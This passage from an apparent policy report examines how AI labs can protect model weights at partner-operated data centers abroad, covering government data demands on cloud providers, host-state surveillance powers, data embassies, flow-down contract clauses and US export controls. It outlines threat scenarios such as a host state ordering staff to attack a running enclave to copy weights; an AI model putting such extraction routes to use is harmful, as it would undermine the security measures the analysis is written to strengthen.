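Published counts of government demands are also weaker evidence than they look. Google's representative told a French National Assembly committee that American law prevented the company from detailing orders under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), and that its transparency report gives only a range, such as 0 to 500. AWS said its reports covered every kind of request, including secret ones. The committee's chairman questioned how a company could publish exact counts of orders that the law keeps secret.

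### Microsoft's German cloud and its trustee

Microsoft had already tried to put customers' data beyond the reach of American orders. It announced a German cloud in 2015 and opened it in September 2016, keeping customer data in two German data centers under the control of T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom. Microsoft (2016) called T-Systems a "data trustee" and said nobody could access the data without permission from the trustee or the customer.

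Schwartz describes how the two companies divided control. Microsoft supplied the network and software, but only T-Systems held the keys, and T-Systems answered all outside demands for data. If Microsoft needed access for maintenance, it followed four steps:

1. Microsoft asked for access.
2. T-Systems checked the request.
3. T-Systems granted supervised access to one service for only as long as the task required.
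4. The access ended when the work did.

A US court could still order Microsoft to hand over data, but Microsoft would have had nothing readable to provide. German authorities could give orders to T-Systems, and customers accepted this because they trusted German law. The cloud closed before any reported American case tested the arrangement.

Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and, according to its *Welcome to Azure Germany*, set the closure for 29 October 2021. The company said that customers' needs had shifted and that isolation from its global network limited its ability to offer the flexibility and consistency they now wanted. Nextcloud's *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction* blames high prices and problems with stability, performance and security. Nextcloud sells competing software, so it had a reason to judge the service harshly,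 but the two accounts are compatible. The trustee cloud's commercial failure does not mean that it failed to protect data from government demands.

A lab could copy the four steps almost unchanged for a partner's maintenance work, but it should not copy the choice of trustee. T-Systems was a local company that kept the keys away from a foreign provider. If the state-linked partner at the example site had that role, the host state could order it to use the keys.

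France has since gone further, with two French-owned services, Bleu and S3NS, that run Microsoft's and Google's technology. The French National Assembly heard that Microsoft has no shares in Bleu and no operational control over it, and that Google has only an observer's seat at S3NS, with no vote or veto. That independence is attractive to a French ministry. But a lab whose model ran in such a cloud would be in the same position as Microsoft or Google. Its most valuable file would be on the machines of a company that had promised its customers to stay independent of the lab.

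### Apple's keys in China

Apple's iCloud service in China is the closest precedent for a lab operating abroad, because the main concern there was the host government. Chinese legislation that took effect in 2017 required local companies to operate cloud services. On 28 February 2018 Apple moved its mainland users' accounts to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. MacRumors (2018) reported that new terms gave both Apple and GCBD access to all the stored data.

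The more important change was the location of the keys. *Apple moves to store iCloud keys in China, raising human rights fears* (Nellis and Cadell, 2018) reports that Apple had previously kept them in the United States, so Chinese police who wanted an account's contents had to go through the American legal system. Once the keys were in China, the police could give Apple an order under Chinese law, which does not require a court's approval. Apple replied that it alone, not its partner, would control the keys and that there was no "backdoor".

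Even if Apple's statement was accurate, it may have offered little protection, because a government can order a company that controls a key inside the country to use it. Nellis and Cadell report that Apple received 176 requests from China between mid-2013 and mid-2017 and gave no account contents in response. At that time, however, the keys were held outside China.

American law generally bars US providers from giving the contents of communications to foreign governments. The New York Times reported in 2021 that the Chinese authorities avoided that restriction by sending their demands to Apple's partner, GCBD, instead of Apple. It also reported that state employees physically managed the computers and that the encryption keys were in the same data centers as the data they protected.

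By July 2018, GCBD had moved the iCloud data to servers belonging to the state-owned China Telecom, according to MacRumors. Apple's *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions* still allow GCBD to use third parties' servers. A lab could investigate its partner and still have its weights end up on the servers of a company it has never investigated, unless its contract prevents that.

### The UK's order on encrypted backups

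In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it a way into backups protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature under which only the user has the keys. The Washington Post revealed the order in February and reported that it covered users worldwide. British law prohibited Apple from confirming that the order existed.

On 21 February Apple stopped offering the feature to new users in the UK. It also took the case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused to keep the basic facts of the case secret. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had dropped its demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the government had issued a new order, this time limited to British users.

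Being unable to read data protects a provider from a state that can only demand existing data, but the UK case shows the limit of this defense. Britain can also order a company to maintain or create the ability to provide data. For a lab, the equivalent would be an order to approve a new version of the loader program that copies the weights after the enclave decrypts them. The operator could not carry out that order alone if the lab's own key server controls which versions are trusted.

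### The prosecutor's email

A government can also make a provider cut someone off. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended services to the court itself. Microsoft acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official being disconnected.

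The dispute over who decided to disconnect Khan has not been fully resolved in public. The fear of being cut off also appears in the French Senate's July 2025 report, which rejected Bleu as a lasting solution partly because American suppliers could interrupt access to the technology Bleu runs on.

This case helps explain what a host state might want from a lab. A government that has put billions into a site will fear that Washington could order the lab to switch off the model. Local staff, local keys and a copy of the weights would protect the host against that. A lab should expect a partner to ask for these things in good faith, but it should still refuse to give up the keys.

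| Dispute | Who could order whom | Who could read the data | Could the company disclose the order? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Ireland, 2013–18 | US, Microsoft | Microsoft | Yes, it fought in open court | Moot after the CLOUD Act |
| Schrems II, 2020 | US, American providers | Usually the provider | Often not | Privacy Shield struck down |
| German trustee cloud, 2016–21 | Germany, T-Systems; US, Microsoft | T-Systems | Depended on German law for T-Systems | Closed |
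| iCloud in China, from 2018 | China, Apple and GCBD | Apple and, under its terms, GCBD | Apple publishes totals | Still running |
| UK order to Apple, 2025 | UK, Apple | Only users | No | Feature withdrawn for new UK users; narrower order reported |
| Microsoft France testimony, 2025 | US, Microsoft | Microsoft, unless the customer held the keys | Not always | No guarantee |
| Prosecutor's email, 2025 | US, Microsoft, through sanctions | Not at issue | Sanctions were public | Prosecutor disconnected |

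### Where the comparison with weights fails

Cloud companies now sell "sovereign" features to reassure European customers. They promise local storage, staff and keys, and no access for the foreign provider. Where the host state is the threat, each of these features moves control toward that state. An operator may therefore be advertising exactly the arrangement a lab should avoid, so the lab should ask which country's sovereignty is meant.

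A second difference is legal. Schrems could bring a case because EU law gives people rights over their personal data, which independent authorities enforce. Nobody has comparable rights over a weights file. Trade-secret law is its main legal protection, along with contract and perhaps copyright, but deals mostly with competitors and disloyal employees. The EU's trade secrets directive leaves in place national rules that require companies to disclose secrets to public authorities. A lab could therefore have no case against a ministry that lawfully ordered a copy of its model, even if it could win damages from a rival that stole it.

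Demands for model weights would also differ in purpose from demands for user data. Police usually want one suspect's messages, so a judge can assess the request and narrow it. Weights contain little that would help solve an ordinary crime. A state that demanded them would more likely want the model's abilities, and one copy would provide all of them permanently. Criminal procedure is therefore a poor guide to such a demand, and powers over national security, emergencies or licensing matter more.

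A serving site handles millions of user conversations, which, unlike model weights, closely resemble the emails in the older disputes. Google told the French National Assembly that it receives about 15,000 demands a year in France alone and answers 80% of them. The first legal order to reach a lab's foreign site will probably be about a user. Complying with it would not break a promise to protect the weights, but mishandling it could give officials administrator access to machines that also hold the weights.

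### What five host states can order

The table compares the government powers most likely to affect model weights in five countries. It is a starting point for local legal advice, especially in the two Gulf states, where few published court decisions show how officials use these powers.

| Host state | Main powers | Who approves | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Search and seizure under the 2022 criminal procedure law; separate state security powers | Public prosecutors for most searches | Limits of the security powers; whether a company must fetch a key held abroad |
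| Saudi Arabia | Search and seizure under the criminal procedure law; regulators' powers over cloud companies | Public prosecutors for most searches | Whether a company must decrypt data or alter software |
| India | Orders to intercept, monitor or decrypt information in any computer, under section 69 of the Information Technology Act | Senior home affairs officials | Whether a wish to obtain a model could fit the permitted grounds |
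| Norway | Seizure and disclosure orders; broad government powers under the Security Act | Courts in most criminal cases; the cabinet for the broadest security decisions | Whether the security powers could require a handover |
| UK | Hacking warrants, technical capability notices and key disclosure notices | Ministers with a judicial commissioner for warrants and capability notices; usually a judge for key disclosure | Whether a site that serves AI models counts as a telecommunications operator |

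India's statute is the easiest to apply to weights. Section 69 covers information "generated, transmitted, received or stored in any computer resource", and the person in charge of the computer must give access and technical help. Refusal is punishable by up to seven years in prison. The government must cite a ground such as defense, state security, public order or the investigation of a crime. A committee of officials reviews the orders, but no judge has to approve them, and the rules require secrecy. The French Senate lists India and China among the countries with laws similar to the American ones it worries about.

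The British powers are also broad on paper. An equipment interference warrant authorizes officials to hack a device to obtain communications or "any other information", which could include a file of model weights. A separate law from 2000 lets officials who have obtained encrypted material require a person who holds the key to disclose it or decrypt the material. Officials may use these powers only when it is necessary and proportionate, and a lab could challenge an order before a tribunal that has already ruled against the government on secrecy.

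In Norway, police normally need a court order to make someone surrender evidence, although prosecutors can act first in an emergency. When police search a computer system, they can also require people who work with it to provide whatever is needed to access it. It is harder to assess what the government could demand under the Security Act, which lets the cabinet take any decision necessary to prevent a significant threat to national security, even if the activity in question is otherwise legal. The government used the act in 2021 to block the sale of an engine maker to a Russian-controlled company. Ordering a lab to hand over its model would be a much more drastic step than blocking a sale, and a Norwegian court would probably want a very good reason for it.

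Registering in one of the UAE's free zones can give a foreign company less legal protection than it expects. Abu Dhabi Global Market and Dubai's financial center have their own commercial laws and English-language courts, so a lab may reasonably prefer to register its subsidiary there. But federal criminal law still applies inside the zones, and a company registered in one may still have its data center outside it. The UAE's federal data protection law also excludes government authorities that control or process personal data. Saudi Arabia's data protection law allows companies to disclose personal data when a public body requests it for security purposes.

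On paper, the UK and India can demand more than the UAE's published rules clearly allow, but this does not show that Abu Dhabi is safer. Laws that grant powers also set limits on them, and a lab in London or Oslo can challenge a demand in an independent court and expect the government to obey the ruling. Where the state controls the landlord, officials might not need a legal order, because they can get what they want through an instruction from the landlord's chairman.

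### Data embassies

Some governments have proposed to give up part of their legal power over a data center by letting it operate as a data embassy. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* explains that a data embassy is a data center in one country that is under another country's jurisdiction. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first one in 2017. Estonia keeps backups of government databases in a Luxembourg state data center, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian space without permission.

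Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would extend the idea to companies. It defines a hub as a whole data center or a "physically isolated and clearly demarcated section" of one, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) describes three types:

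- A Private Hub, which only a foreign government (the "Guest Country") operates.
- An Extended Hub, which an authorized company operates under the Guest Country's laws, for itself or for others.
- A Virtual Hub, which a local service provider manages, but which is subject to a foreign state's jurisdiction.

According to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*, the Saudi draft law aims to assure foreign investors that their data can remain under their home country's jurisdiction. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, which was online in May 2026, reports that the kingdom had not enacted the draft, so a lab cannot rely on it yet.

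If Saudi Arabia enacted the law, an Extended Hub would suit a lab best. A US cloud company could run the site under American law, and a Saudi prosecutor's order would in principle have no force there. However, the US government would need to take part as the Guest Country. The lab would also want immunity to cover the building, staff and machines as well as the data, because immunity for data alone would not stop Saudi authorities from arresting an engineer or seizing a server.

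A Virtual Hub would be much weaker protection for model weights. The lab would have a better legal argument, but a local provider's employees would still run the machines. The legal argument may be enough for a bank whose main concern is which court can demand its records.

Bahrain has had a related law since 2018. It puts data that foreign customers store in Bahraini data centers under the law of their home state, if the Bahraini government has approved that state. A lab using the AWS region there should check whether the United States is on the approved list and whether the law covers model weights.

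None of these laws would stop a government that is willing to break the agreement and secretly steal from its guest's data center, and the guest may never be able to prove the theft. A data embassy is most useful in a host state that respects its own law but whose officials might otherwise issue an order. If they issued one anyway, the data embassy would give the lab clear grounds to leave.

### The example site under the four questions

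At the example site, the host state has authority over the state-linked partner, the US cloud company's local operations and everyone who works there. The home state has authority over the lab and the cloud company. Of the 225 people who work for the operator or its staffing agency, 115 are in the host state. The other 110 and the lab's 25 staff are elsewhere, so the host state would need another government's help to compel them, unless they travel to the host state or have family or property there.

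The table assumes that the machines use confidential computing and compares two of the arrangements for holding the keys.

| Host state's order | Recipient | If the operator's service holds the key | If the lab's server at home holds the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over the stored weights | Operator | Readable weights | An encrypted file |
| Hand over the servers | Partner | Encrypted disks, then a second order to the operator for the key | Encrypted disks |
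| Attack a machine while it runs | Partner, technicians and local administrators | Possibly readable weights | Possibly readable weights |
| Record users' conversations | Operator | Conversations, unless encrypted all the way to the enclave | The same |
| Produce the key | Lab's local subsidiary | Nothing, if it has no access | Nothing, if it has no access |

The outcomes in the first two rows depend on where the key is held. With the key in the lab's home country, the host state would have to send its demand to the lab, which would at least know about it and could refuse, go to court or ask its own government for help. If the lab had used the operator's key service, an order to 20 local administrators might have been enough, provided their accounts had access to the key.

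The US cloud company would have a reason to resist. The American rule against giving customers' communications to foreign governments arguably covers files that customers store with a cloud provider, including weights. No court has clearly decided whether it does, and the rule has exceptions, including one for CLOUD Act agreements like the one between the UK and the United States. The rule also doesn't bind the partner, which is not an American provider. The host state could send its order to the local company, as China did with GCBD.

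The legal protections end at the third row. The state could order the partner to let specialists attach equipment to a running server, and order a local administrator to give them control of the operating system. The vulnerable Intel and AMD processors would not reliably stop the specialists. The lab might see only that a machine had gone offline, and the people who knew why could be under orders to keep quiet.

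The example site can therefore pass the test for a written demand if the lab keeps the key at home and gives its local subsidiary no access, but it fails if the host state is willing to use its control of the building. Before sending any weights, the lab should get written advice from a local lawyer who does not also work for the partner, with separate answers for the building, the operator, the staff and the subsidiary. If the lawyer cannot say whether the operator is allowed to tell the lab about an order, the lab should assume it is not.

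## Binding the partner through contracts and export licences

A guard at the example site works for a security contractor, so the lab's promise to protect its weights binds him only if every contract linking him to the lab repeats it. Governments can add their own terms, usually as conditions on export licenses for American chips. A partner may fear those conditions more than anything in its contract with the lab.

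### Passing a duty down the chain

A flow-down clause is a contract term that passes one of the lab's duties on to its partner and the partner's subcontractors. Such clauses are routine in other fields. Under EU data protection law, a company that handles personal data for a customer must impose the same duties on any subcontractor it uses, and it remains liable to the customer if the subcontractor fails to meet them. US defense contractors must pass their cybersecurity duties on to subcontractors that handle sensitive military information. A lab's lawyers can borrow a good deal of wording from contracts in both fields.

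Labs' safety commitments are hard to pass on to partners because most are too general. A commitment to protect a model against criminals doesn't specify which security measures the data center's operator must take, so the lab has to turn it into a duty that an outsider could check, such as letting nobody into a machine hall without an escort. The lab should also write the standard out in full in the contract instead of referring to a safety policy that it may later rewrite.

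Then the lab has to bind the right company. At the example site, the lab would probably rent computing power from the US cloud company, which would have its own contract with the partner for the building and chips. The lab would have no contract with the partner, and in most legal systems it could not sue the partner for breaking its contract with the cloud company. Banks that finance power stations and toll roads solve a similar problem by having the builder and operator sign a "direct agreement" with the bank, alongside their contracts with each other. A lab could ask the partner for a direct agreement that includes the security duties.

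The closest public evidence that labs already bind partners through contracts is Anthropic's 2025 statement that its partners had to implement "equivalent security controls". This implies that Anthropic passes some security requirements on to its partners by contract, but it has not published the wording.

### Clauses for the example site

The table assumes that the lab has a direct agreement with the partner as well as its contract with the cloud company.

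| Promise | Flow-down clause | Evidence of compliance | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted areas | The partner admits only people on a list the lab has approved, and a lab escort attends every repair | Live door records and camera feeds, with a copy in the home state | Exceptions for cooling faults and official visitors become routine |
| Staff vetting | Each employer checks its staff to an agreed standard, within local law, and the lab may refuse anyone | Names, employers and dates of checks, matched against the door records | The clause says "employees" and misses agency staff, such as the 80 technicians |
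| Audit and surprise inspection | The lab's inspectors may enter at any hour, open racks and copy records | Inspection reports, including the minutes between arrival and entry | Guards keep the inspectors at the gate while someone makes calls |
| Notice of incidents | Every company tells the lab directly about a suspected breach, before it finishes investigating | Drills that record when each company noticed and when it called | The duty starts at a "confirmed" breach, and the partner decides what it has confirmed |
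| Subcontractors | Nobody hires a new subcontractor without the lab's consent, and the same terms apply at every tier | A full list, with signed copies of the terms | The terms stop at the first tier, and the cleaning company hires through another agency |
| Change of control | The partner gives notice before its owners, directors or lenders change, and the lab may leave without penalty | Ownership records, board lists and loan agreements | The clause counts shares and misses a new chairman |
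| Suspension | The lab may stop serving on reasonable suspicion and owes no rent during an investigation | A rehearsal in which the lab really does stop | The rent continues, so the lab never uses the right |
| Exit | The lab may destroy its keys and data, and the partner surrenders every drive | Witnessed destruction, checked against drive serial numbers | Failed drives have already gone back to the manufacturer under warranty |

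Operators often offer a security certificate in place of inspections. For American cloud companies, this is usually a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm tests the company's controls. The report is useful, but it can exclude a subcontractor's controls, which auditors call the carve-out method. The operator of the example site could have a clean SOC 2 report that does not cover the 370 people who work for the partner and its contractors. The assessor should look for the list of excluded companies before reading the results.

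Inspections also cannot be a surprise if the inspectors have to apply for a visa, because the application gives advance notice. The lab could station two inspectors in the host state permanently, but they would then be as exposed to its police as everyone else there.

The change-of-control clause needs careful drafting if the partner is state-linked, because the state can replace the directors without selling a share. Control can also change through debt, though less obviously. If the partner borrowed against the chips and defaulted, the lender could claim the machines with the lab's data still on them. The lender should agree in writing not to take the machines until the lab has erased its data.

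### What is public about real contracts

The best public source on a lab's contracts is the S-1 that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out Anthropic's terms with its four largest suppliers of computing power.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | If Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and fails to remedy it; Anthropic can also cancel capacity that never arrived |
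| Google | About $114.5 billion | July 2033 | If Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to remedy it |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | April 2036 | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to remedy it |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic owes the minimum payments to Microsoft, Google and Amazon "regardless of actual usage". The right to leave after an unremedied breach works much better for late delivery than for theft. A supplier that let someone copy the weights could fix the flaw within the time the contract allows and argue that it had remedied the breach. Anthropic would then still owe the money even though the thief had the model. A lab should ask for wording that treats the loss of weights as a breach that cannot be remedied.

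The SpaceXAI deal is easier to leave, but Verdict found in SpaceX's filing that both companies have the same 90-day right to end it. The filing put the original deal at $1.25 billion a month.

Anthropic is also moving toward sites that other companies build and run for it. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the Anthropic Direct program, in which partners find the land and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic leases computing capacity from them. Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, reports that the first such facility opened this year and that the filing names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations services. The one large venture with a stated location, which Macquarie (2026) announced with Singapore's sovereign fund GIC, will focus on the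 United States at first. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, lists Nscale, the British company behind the Narvik plan, among Anthropic's suppliers but doesn't say where the capacity is located.

These accounts of the S-1 cover price, duration and cancellation, but not staff vetting, inspections, subcontractors or what a supplier owes if someone steals the weights. They also don't separate foreign sites from American ones. No lab, including OpenAI for Stargate UAE, appears to have published the security terms for a partner-operated site abroad.

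An assessor can look next at the exhibits to the S-1 and its amendments. US rules require a company to attach contracts on which its business substantially depends, but allow it to black out terms that it treats as confidential and that are not material to investors. The company may well black out security schedules, but the assessor would then at least know which document to request.

### A right to suspend that the lab can afford

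A lab short of computing power will be reluctant to turn any of it off. Anthropic's S-1, as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". Anthropic's bills would continue even if it shut some of that compute down. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of the company's obligations fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, and Kahn notes that many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

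Some suppliers also invest in the labs. Zinner writes that Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in further financing as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity under their commercial agreements. A security dispute that delayed a site could therefore delay the lab's funding.

Suppose the lab at the example site earns $10 per million output tokens and pays $5 million a day in rent (both figures are invented). At 10 million tokens per second, it earns $100 a second, or $8.64 million a day. If it suspended the site for two weeks and could not move the traffic elsewhere, it would lose about $121 million in sales and still owe $70 million in rent. If the contract stopped the rent during an investigation, the suspension would leave the lab about $51 million worse off than normal operation, instead of $121 million.

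Even $51 million is a lot to give up over a suspicion. The lab should therefore also have the right to suspend part of the site. Closing one hall in ten for two weeks would cost about a tenth as much, and executives would be more likely to approve it.

### Enforcing a contract against a state-linked partner

Few labs would want to sue a state-linked partner in the host state's own courts. International contracts usually send disputes to private arbitrators in a neutral city such as London or Singapore. More than 170 countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, have joined the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which national courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. Host-state courts may still refuse to enforce an award that they judge contrary to their country's public policy.

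Arbitration is also slow. A full case often takes more than a year, and even an emergency arbitrator typically has about two weeks to rule. A thief at the example site could copy the weights in 56 hours by using the unused capacity under the egress limit.

A state-linked partner might claim sovereign immunity, the rule that one country's courts do not normally judge another state. American and British law make exceptions for commercial dealings and for states that have agreed to arbitrate, so the claim would probably fail. Collecting damages is harder, because courts give separate and stronger protection to state property such as embassies and central bank reserves. The partner should waive immunity from enforcement as well as from being sued, and the lab should know which commercial assets the partner has outside the host state.

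That waiver would not bind the host state's intelligence service. If the service took the weights, the lab would have no contract with it to enforce. The lab's claim against the state would concern secret government conduct, for which immunity is strongest and evidence is hardest to get.

A contract also cannot make the partner break local law. English courts, for example, generally will not enforce a duty that is illegal where it must be performed. If officials order the partner to keep a visit secret, the clause requiring notice may fail just when the lab needs it. The lab could ask for a warrant canary, a monthly confirmation that the partner has received no such order, and treat a missing confirmation as grounds for suspension. But a hostile court might rule that the partner's silence breaches the secrecy order.

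Suppliers usually cap their liability to customers such as the lab, often at around a year's fees, and exclude lost profits. At $5 million a day, a year's fees at the example site come to about $1.8 billion, which is enough to concern most data center operators. But the lab would have to prove its loss, and a copy of the weights that a government keeps for its own use is hard to value. Agreeing on a fixed sum in advance avoids that problem, and English courts will enforce the sum unless it is out of all proportion to the interest it protects. The sum might deter the partner from a breach, but paying it would not recover the weights.

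The most reliable remedies are therefore those the lab can carry out without help. If the lab's own server releases the keys that machines need to start, the lab can refuse to start any more on the day it becomes suspicious. The contract then only needs to confirm that refusing is not a breach and stop the lab's rent payments.

### How Microsoft found out about Unit 8200

The right to suspend a service is of little use to a company that can't detect violations. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 of Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May, after earlier reports about the military's use of its products, Microsoft had said that its reviews found no evidence of harm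 to people in Gaza, but that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

Microsoft ordered a new review. On 25 September, 50 days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The reviewers used Microsoft's own accounts, messages and other business records, and did not look at the customer's content because Microsoft promises customers privacy. Smith credited the Guardian with providing information that Microsoft could not access.

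By then the recordings were apparently gone. The Guardian reported that the unit moved up to 8,000 terabytes out of a Dutch data center within days of the first story. That is up to 4,000 times the size of the weights file at the example site.

The case shows that a large American company will enforce its terms against part of a friendly state's military, though Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry. But Microsoft did not monitor compliance with its ban on surveillance, and it acted only after journalists had found the violation. A lab at a partner's site would be the customer instead of the provider, but it would have the same difficulty. If it cannot inspect the door records, egress counts and list of subcontractors, it will learn about a breach only if someone else reveals it.

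### Microsoft's agreement with G42

Few partner agreements have any public details. One that does is the binding assurance agreement that Microsoft and G42 signed in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The companies negotiated it in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Its full text is not public.

Microsoft described parts of its agreement with G42 to Reuters the following month. Microsoft could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London, which would let it pursue G42's assets in many countries without relying on the UAE's courts. G42 would have to know who its customers were and could not use the technology for surveillance. Smith said the deal could eventually involve sending model weights to the UAE. For that stage, Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate area for the chips and weights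 with its own entry restrictions.

G42 has already accepted penalties and foreign arbitration in its agreement with Microsoft, which is a useful precedent for OpenAI or any other lab dealing with the company. But the agreement protects Microsoft's technology, and nothing public suggests that another lab could enforce it. The penalties also depend on someone detecting a breach.

The US government was mainly concerned about China at the time. G42 had agreed to cut its ties with Chinese suppliers, including the telecom company Huawei. In December 2024 Reuters, citing Axios, reported that the first chip license for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE required Microsoft to keep out people working for organizations based in China, among others. That condition would not have excluded an Emirati technician acting on orders from the UAE government.

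### The weights control that Washington never enforced

The United States has written one general export control specifically for model weights, the AI diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in January 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, companies would have needed a license to export the weights of a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) to any country if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule made exceptions for companies from the United States and its close allies.

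The diffusion rule also set baseline security requirements for data centers seeking advance approval to receive large numbers of chips. Some of those requirements were due to start on 15 January 2026, according to JD Supra, but they did not take effect then because the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The diffusion rule stayed on the books for 18 months after the May 2025 announcement that people often describe as its end. BIS formally repealed most of it on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this removed 4E091, the export category for model weights. A contract that cites 4E091 or the diffusion rule's security standards now cites repealed law. The parties can still copy the old standards into the contract as private terms.

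### Chip licenses for G42 and Humain

The administration announced an AI partnership with the UAE in the same month that it abandoned the diffusion rule. The UAE agreed to align its national security regulations with American ones, including protections against the diversion of US technology to other countries. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth of them going to G42. The partnership's published outline contains no standard for protecting a lab's weights.

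The stricter terms are probably in the chip export licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain, the Saudi state-backed company. It said both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. The requirements might cover guards, staff nationality and inspections, which would all help protect model weights, or they might only require proof that the chips are still on site.

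Violating a chip export license carries much heavier penalties than breaching most contracts. The violator can face a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction, criminal charges and the loss of access to future American exports. For a partner building a 5-gigawatt campus, losing access to future chips would be worse than any likely damages award.

But limiting the number of chips does little to stop the use of a stolen model. One copy of the example site's model fits on seven chips, or 0.02% of one company's 35,000. Seven chips would be too few to serve a country, but enough to study the model or remove its safeguards.

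### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department briefly imposed a much broader control on one lab's models in 2026. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, as Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) first reported. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement also covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

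As worded, the controls applied to hosting abroad. Sending the weights to a foreign data center would have been an export, moving them from there to another country would have been a re-export, and handing them to a new operator in the same country would have been a transfer. A license would also have had to cover any foreign administrator who could open the model. It is less clear whether labs had to bring back weights already stored abroad, since leaving a file where it is does not obviously transfer it to anyone.

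Officials reportedly issued the order because they worried that users could bypass the models' safeguards and use their hacking abilities, a concern unrelated to foreign data centers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the order unprecedented and noted that the government had not published it. The order's legal basis was also open to challenge, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had long treated remote use of software as falling outside export controls, and that a bill before Congress would give Commerce the power it was claiming.

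On 26 June, Commerce dropped the license requirement for listed organizations receiving Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that the exemption covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce kept the right to change the list "at any time". Commerce later withdrew the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 completely, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

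With that letter withdrawn and the weights category gone, a US lab no longer appears to need a license specifically for sending its weights to a country such as the UAE, though embargoes and bans on particular recipients still apply. But the Commerce Department has shown that it can stop a model overnight with an unpublished letter, so a contract for a foreign site should give the lab the right to withdraw the model and stop paying if its home government orders the withdrawal. Zinner mentions "certain adjustments and exceptions" to the minimum payments Anthropic owes Google and Amazon, but it is undisclosed whether they cover an export order.

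### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that repealed the diffusion rule also closed a gap in the chip controls. American law already restricted shipping advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a third country. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

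The US Bureau of Industry and Security now requires exporters to get a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement also applies if the data center takes on such customers after the chips arrive.

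The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That is 0.3% of the computing power Epoch AI estimates for the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE. Splitting a customer's work between linked buildings does not avoid the threshold.

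The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is American and the exporter files reports. A lab choosing a site in one of those countries would find licensing easier if the US cloud company owned the chips than if a local partner did.

The Bureau of Industry and Security writes in its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the restrictions will make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The partner at the example site could need a license if it rented its chips to a Chinese company after the lab left. But the rule would not apply if the partner copied the lab's weights and ran them for its own government's ministries, as long as the host state was not itself on the embargo list.

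### Whether government terms protect the weights

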